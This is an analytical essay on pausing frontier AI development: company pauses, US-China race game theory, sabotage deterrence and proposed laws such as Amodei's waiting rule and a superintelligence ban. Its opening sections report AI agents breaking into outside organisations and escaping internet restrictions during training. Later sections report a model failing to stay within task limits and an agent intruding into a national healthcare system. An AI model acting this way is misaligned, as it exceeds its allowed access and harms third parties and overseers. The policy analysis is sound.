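Anthropic also halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

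#### OpenAI's two pauses

The August pause began after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited form of these abilities fairly quickly. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products continued.

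OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and expand monitoring. Monitoring now takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run, an expense that continues after training resumes. OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost in total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the delay to research may have cost it far more.

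In mid-August, OpenAI's head of alignment, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. It released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

The new controls soon failed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. It says OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume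 training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks, according to a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI gave up a finished product it could have sold, which is better evidence of restraint than a promise about later models.

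OpenAI soon launched more models. A headline in HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* refers to the launch of GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol by the start of December, with better performance at lower cost.

#### Anthropic's delay and waiting rule

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident or credible fear of one led to the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Anthropic is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

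Some capability research continues in smaller internal projects during Anthropic's delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If those projects help Anthropic train the next model more efficiently, it can recover part of the lost time. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may cause a slowdown that is harder to make up, because they are no longer improving capabilities.

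*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead, and would put it behind if it were only a month ahead.

The 14-day rule covers each new model that advances the frontier. For two weeks after training ends, Anthropic's researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law with a longer wait. Researchers can still use the previous model for capability work, so the rule delays only the extra gain from using the new one. Its more important purpose is to give people time to study a model before they use it to build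 its successor.

### What rivals did meanwhile

A pause at one company did not stop the others from releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause and ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after it had decided to delay pretraining. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. These companies had probably planned their releases long before, so the dates do not show that anyone rushed to exploit a rival's pause.

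The year's events partly fit Armstrong and colleagues' theory. The companies blamed competition for the pace, asked for joint limits and, where they gave a date, returned to training within weeks. But Anthropic held Mythos back on its own for about four months and, by Amodei's account, probably lost a large part of its lead. This contradicts a simple version of the theory, in which no company ever slows down alone, but it is consistent with the model, in which a company with a large enough lead would slow down.

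A harder test would be whether a company accepts falling behind. OpenAI's pauses do not show that it would, because stopping may have been good business when another attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government action. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test because no incident forced it. But the delay could also have served Anthropic's commercial interests if the company judged that its lead was large enough, or that its security was too weak to protect a valuable new model.

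### Delays that outsiders cannot check

The public can see when a company withholds a release, but not when it postpones training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see training start in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough.

The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and said in it that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The blog complains that Anthropic first presented the delay as a business risk and later as safety leadership. It also argues that the company's warnings tend to come near product launches and fundraising, but concedes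 that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

The waiting rule is even harder to verify. A verifier would have to know when training ended, which research jobs used the new model, and whether each job was for safety or capability. The last can be hard to judge, since a better method of finding a model's mistakes may make it both safer and more capable. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches replies that the essay names nobody to check the 14 days or publish a record.

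Independent evaluators could fill part of this gap. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. If they had employee-like access, they could look at training schedules and computing logs. How much the public learns would depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

AI companies, like the public, cannot tell how safely other labs operate. OpenAI complains that it makes "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards." A company that slows down cannot tell whether the others have slowed too, so it may give up its lead for nothing. Everyone would gain from restraint, but each company gains from breaking it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI called for international standards in September, partly to solve such collective action problems.

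## Why do governments race, and could the United States and China slow down together?

A government can solve the companies' problem within its borders by ordering all of them to slow down at once, but nobody has the authority to give that order to governments. The United States and China are therefore in much the same position as two rival laboratories, except that they also have to worry about each other's militaries.

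### What a state might gain

The military reason for wanting AGI first concerns nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power is fairly safe from attack as long as it could strike back. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could remove a rival's ability to retaliate by finding its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a defence that no missile gets through. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a decisive military advantage and quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

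Others doubt that the advantage would be so large or last so long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power. It also cites analysts who expect spies to wipe out any lead.

AGI could also shift power through economic growth. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year because of AGI while the other grows by 3 per cent. After ten years the first is almost twice as large as the second and can afford a much bigger army. But Katzke and Futerman point out that this gain might depend on how well a country spread AGI through its economy, rather than on whether it built AGI first.

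A government that doesn't want to dominate anyone may still pursue AGI because it fears a rival could use it to dominate others. Its project then frightens the rival, a situation political scientists call a security dilemma. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

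### The choice as a game

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that began in the 1950s at RAND, an American policy research institute. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies it to AGI. Whether the description is right depends on how likely each government thinks it is that somebody will lose control of the AI.

Suppose each government either races to build superintelligence or holds back. In this illustrative scoring, a state gets 100 for a safe victory and dominance over its rival, 60 for today's balance of power, 20 for life under the rival's dominance, and 0 for a loss of control, which ruins everyone. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The tables show the score each state can expect on average, with the American figure first.

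If both governments put the chance of losing control at 10 per cent:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| US races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

If both put it at 50 per cent:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| US races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

At 10 per cent, the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 54 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 per cent, each would rather hold back if the other does, but would still race if the other races. Restraint is then a coordination problem, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

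With these scores, the game changes when the risk reaches 40 per cent, because racing alone is then worth no more than today's balance. A government that mainly wants to be safe might value today's balance at 95, and it would prefer joint restraint at any risk above 5 per cent. Two governments that see the same danger can therefore disagree about whether to race.

Both governments have to think the risk is high before either will slow down. If Washington puts it at 10 per cent and Beijing puts it at 50, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, expecting this, will race too.

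Even when both states are frightened, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. With these scores and a 50 per cent risk, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. At a risk of 80 per cent, a one-in-six chance is enough. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, where mutual restraint is worth 10 and mutual racing 1, a state needs only a one-in-nine chance. They conclude that an agreement could work even if the parties could not check compliance perfectly.

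#### When one country is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a leader and a laggard to this kind of game. In their model, racing has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and pausing has none. They vary how bad the states think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, and find four possible situations.

| Situation | Leader | Laggard | When it arises |
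|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing |
| Trust | Does what it expects the laggard to do | Does what it expects the leader to do | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader fears catastrophe, while the laggard fears it less and sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe |

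Preemption is most likely when the two countries are almost level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is rising, though they accept that there currently seems to be little room for one. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which show the views of researchers and voters rather than those of governments. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

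*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a state races whenever leading is better than following, even if it expects to lose by racing. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region" and predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because they do not change what each side stands to gain or lose. Katzke and Futerman think two frightened states that are both holding back would have no reason to start racing, whereas in this model each state races to avoid being second.

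Researchers at RAND have studied both possibilities. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model and includes the returns that states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI. Those returns give a state a reason to keep investing even if it never expects to win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a model includes existential risks that build up over time.

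### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China.

Aschenbrenner made a fuller version of this argument in 2024. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable because superintelligence could greatly help a government watch and manipulate people. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to build a large lead. It could then give up part of that lead to improve safety, much as the leading team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

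This is a serious objection to a halt in democracies alone, but it is much weaker against a joint one. If China also stopped, no authoritarian state would build AGI first. Amodei would then have to rely on his other reasons for calling a halt undesirable.

The lead may also be too short to give him the extra year or two he wants for safety work. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes, democracies that slowed down alone would lose their lead well before gaining even one year. Strict export controls might lengthen the lead, but the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls and now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. So his plan needs either tighter controls or Chinese cooperation.

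It also assumes that China would let the United States pull far ahead. Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for not explaining how the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, or how it would then get China to accept its terms. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

### Whether the race defeats itself

The assumptions behind racing are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions count against racing, because they imply that a country in the race faces three dangers in turn.

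The first danger is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Better security does not remove this danger, since a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack. A country could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, if it could hide the project, or if the race was so close that they still expected to win, in which case it would have no time to spend on safety.

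The next danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in the AI's abilities, because rivals could match gradual progress. But a sudden jump also gives researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. If they fail, the state will be unable to control a system more powerful than its own army.

Finally, a state that kept control of the system might still lose its democracy. Whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman think a project built quickly and in secret would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy.

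They admit that a frightened state might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, they will build it. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10 per cent would make restraint safer.

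This critique works best against people who want a crash programme for military dominance. It applies less to a government that wants AI for economic growth, because that goal does not depend on a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, and want one limited to superintelligence, which they expect states can distinguish from civilian AI. That distinction was more plausible in 2024 than in late 2026, when the models companies sold to businesses were closely related to those they used to speed up AI research, so it would be harder to ban one without limiting the other.

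### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that states could stop one another without a treaty. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain a monopoly through superintelligence, so none would try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist rather than calling for attacks, and that states could make it stable if they maintained it carefully.

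States could start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that they could corrupt a rival's models or attack its chip supply. It gives three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but not that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, since all three targets had gone ahead. None was as powerful a rival as China is today.

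Another difficulty is that, in the game above, the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Suppose sabotage would succeed half the time and return both states to today's balance. At a 10 per cent risk of losing control, racing alone would still be worth 75, compared with 60 for holding back. A state that tried and failed would lose little except money. To deter it, its rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as war.

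That threat may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues, who cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They concede that a state might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable.

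*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability also requires each side to see what the other is doing. Satellites can photograph data centres, but they would not have shown the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which came mostly from using AI in research. Accidents could also cause confusion. According to Hindustan Times, Senator Bernie Sanders said Australia's prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's healthcare system. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory's systems, Beijing might take it for sabotage.

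In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself more resilient and counter its adversaries' military uses of AI, rather than concentrate on winning the race or try to slow it. Much of this would be useful under any policy, but it would do little to stop a developer from losing control of a superintelligence.

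### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace in September because he thought it would let China catch up. TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its title with the employees' statement, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". This is the reasoning of someone in a prisoner's dilemma. He took a similar position in November at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that people had to be careful with the technology.

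The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the term does not imply a policy on systems far more capable than people. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps similar to his own embedded evaluators. Audits and committees may make development more careful, but they do not limit its speed.

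China did not welcome the companies' calls either. TechRadar reports that Beijing described them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written in his essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so Beijing may have been reacting partly to that claim rather than to the idea of slowing down.

It is not clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons nor public statements that suggest a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." But Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than the government's, but private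 companies also do most of the development in the United States. The lack of public statements is also weak evidence, because a state racing in secret would be unlikely to announce it. More worryingly, Rendall and colleagues argue that China may start to race if it becomes convinced that the United States already has.

### The dialogue between them

The two governments have started to talk about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations in September. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan,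 2026) also reports plans for a channel for AI incidents.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims of the US-China AI dialogue in a speech in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that each side would promptly warn the other of serious incidents through the channel. Bessent also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences, and that they would take the dialogue further at Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen.

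After that meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Even if both sides keep to it, it would not stop companies from building stronger models, because it covers only military use of AI.

Still, the dialogue could matter for a later slowdown. An incident channel would make it easier to tell a runaway agent from an act of sabotage. Exchanging test methods could help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger, which both need to know to cooperate in a trust dilemma. But reassuring test results could weaken the case for slowing down. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might help even if broader agreements fail, because whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how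 to align it.

### Britain's proposed compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker in September. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a tipping point, and cited a letter from the AI Security Institute. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times) reports that the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute saw "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

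IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact has four parts: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefits for the public. As reported, none is a limit on speed or capability. A requirement that people be able to intervene could in principle stop a developer from releasing a model it could not control, but this would depend on wording that states have yet to negotiate.

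Burnham hopes that leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, will agree to the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He accepts that the world cannot wait until then to act. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would be eight times as long by the summit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament. The G20 cannot impose binding rules, and Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes even a strong joint statement difficult.

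### What voters want

American polls suggest the public is more cautious than the president. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They also report that about 60 per cent supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. If both figures are roughly right, some supporters of a pause had other worries, such as jobs or misinformation.

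Roussel and colleagues add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the institute's 2025 finding that 64 per cent opposed building superintelligence before it is safe. The institute's question includes a safety condition that makes waiting attractive. Respondents did not have to weigh a later cure for a disease against a lower risk, or say whether the United States should stop if China carries on.

In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Hindustan Times reports his claims that 81 per cent of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI and that 70 per cent oppose AI data centres in their communities, but it does not give the poll questions or describe the samples. People can want more regulation without wanting a halt, and can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices. All these polls surveyed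 only Americans, so they cannot show whether people in China would support a joint slowdown.

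## What would a law or treaty have to contain to stop AGI development?

A law or treaty that limited only new training runs would leave gaps, because developers can also give a finished model further training or use it to design better training methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists several powers that governments may need, including the power to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and, depending on how capable AI has become, research on algorithms.

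Four designs from 2025 and 2026 would use these powers to different degrees, ranging from a wait of two or three months to a worldwide halt that could last decades.

| Design | What it forbids | Threshold | Who enforces it | Penalty | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Using a new model to improve its successor for 60 to 90 days; training or releasing models that fail safety standards | Models at or near the frontier | A US agency and licensed auditors | Orders to stop; liability for harm | Careful companies can carry on to AGI; no force abroad |
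| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI, until rules exist | Human-level ability in many fields | A new US department | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Nobody can test for the threshold before training; no force abroad |
| Hardwired pause | Making chips that can train frontier models | The design of the chip | States that control chip suppliers | Loss of the agreement's benefits | Chips already sold; better algorithms |
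| Draft agreement by MIRI researchers | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips, some research | 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100 chips | A coalition led by the US and China | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Needs both superpowers; research is hard to police |

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published his outline for American legislation on 30 November. He thinks only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Mynavi News sets out his five principles, which would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier:

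1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it, use it internally or release it. They also publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or auditors it has licensed, test the model. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the agency can stop the model's training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators with employee-like access check the company's safety work.
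4. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, the company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The agency can extend the wait.
5. A model that reaches a given level of ability has to meet matching standards of safety and security. If it does not, the agency can stop its training or deployment.

The waiting period slows development more when models would otherwise follow one another quickly. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each model with the help of the last. A 90-day wait would increase this to 270 days, or one and a half times as long. If AI cut the building time to ten days, the same wait would increase it to 100 days, or ten times as long. The company could therefore build at most about four generations of models a year, however good AI became at research. As with Anthropic's 14-day rule, researchers could keep working with the previous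 model during the wait, so at today's pace the delay would be smaller than in this example.

The rule limits how often a company can make a large improvement to its model, but not how large each one can be. A company could also avoid the rule by dividing a large improvement into small ones. Ten updates of 5 per cent each make a model 63 per cent better, though none of them looks dramatic. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each update with the last model that went through a full wait, rather than with the previous update.

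A law would also have to define which companies are near the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed criteria in June. They would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt universities and small companies, but also a rich developer that stays just below the compute threshold. Anthropic wanted the government to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability.

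Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would instead permanently override state rules, in return for federal reporting duties and a power to order emergency shutdowns. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz worries that the bill leaves enforcement to one Commerce Department official. If that official were not interested in enforcing the law, nobody else could, and the states could no longer act themselves.

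In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want the government first to specify when automated AI research would become severely dangerous, without restricting anything yet. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. The researchers are not certain that even this would do more good than harm. Their approach avoids slowing harmless models, but depends on the government recognising the threshold in time. Amodei's wait would apply to every large advance, whether or not anyone had shown it to be dangerous.

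Critics of Amodei's plan say it would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They are right that a company could meet every standard, observe every waiting period and still build superintelligence. Amodei would accept that outcome if the standards were good enough. People who think no standards would suffice need a law that forbids building superintelligence.

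### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill of this kind on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

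A system that only "matches" people is an AGI, so this wording would permanently ban AGI too, despite the bill's title. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a narrower ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, which would leave human-level AI legal.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Banning these precursors would let regulators act earlier, since they might otherwise recognise a superintelligence only when it was too late to stop it. But today's chatbots can already write a convincing lie, so unless the law sets a high threshold for deception, it would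 forbid many systems that people use every day.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and procedures for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause has no fixed end date, so it would last longer if Congress were slow to fund the department or confirm its head. Sanders and Casar's summary does not define "advanced AI", so it is unclear how much of the industry would have to stop.

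Anyone who tried to get around the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The bill would not apply to foreign developers, although it would make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of American policy. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. He argues that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it will tolerate. That is a good reason to regulate American companies, but it does not address the concern about foreign ones.

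#### Prospects in Congress

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Some AI company employees endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. But even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, but the Sanders and Casar bill would still face obstacles. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so they would have to introduce it again. President Trump opposes restrictions of this kind, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Some Democrats also prefer milder measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike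 Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams reports would create only voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

The sponsors' best hope may be an alliance with populists on the right. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have united against data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders had already proposed halting construction of new ones in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which the Senate referred to its commerce committee in March. But Republicans who oppose data centres may still reject a ban on the technology itself.

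### The hardwired pause

A third design would regulate chip factories rather than AI companies. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Three of them at Berkeley, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it for newspapers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. They argue that governments could stop frontier training worldwide for a decade or more.

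Their plan relies on the difference between training a model and running it. When a model answers a question, data flow forward through the network and the weights stay the same. In training, the chips must also measure the model's errors, work backwards through the network and adjust the weights. Factories would stop making chips that do this efficiently and instead make inference-only chips, which are designed just to run trained models. The most extreme kind has an approved model's design and weights built into its circuits, so it can run nothing else. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them while a better model arrives every few months. If frontier models stopped changing, a chip that ran one of them cheaply would be a much better investment.

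#### The supply chain

The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies the main suppliers, and *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates how much of the industry's 2025 output went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips.

| Stage | Suppliers | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) | No estimate |
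| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all | About 12% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC makes most | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About 90% |

ASML in turn depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Shipping a single ASML machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a buyer would struggle to import one unnoticed. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, and that states could halt production if they had to.

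The shares in the table suggest that a ban should target packaging or high-bandwidth memory, because stopping either would mostly affect AI, while stopping advanced processors would mostly affect phones, computers and other products. But some inference-only chips may also need this kind of packaging and memory, so inspectors would have to check each chip's design rather than close the plants. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that inspectors could do this, because AI chips differ noticeably from those in phones.

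The concentration may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a speculative new way of making AI chips without enormous factories, which would make production much harder to track. It also points out that governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold.

Those existing chips are the main difficulty in the first years of a hardwired pause. States would have to register the vast majority of them and, until inference-only chips could replace them, check that nobody was using them for training. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian expects good records because businesses that buy expensive equipment report it to the tax authorities, but this leaves open how well inspectors could find unrecorded chips.

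#### Why a decade

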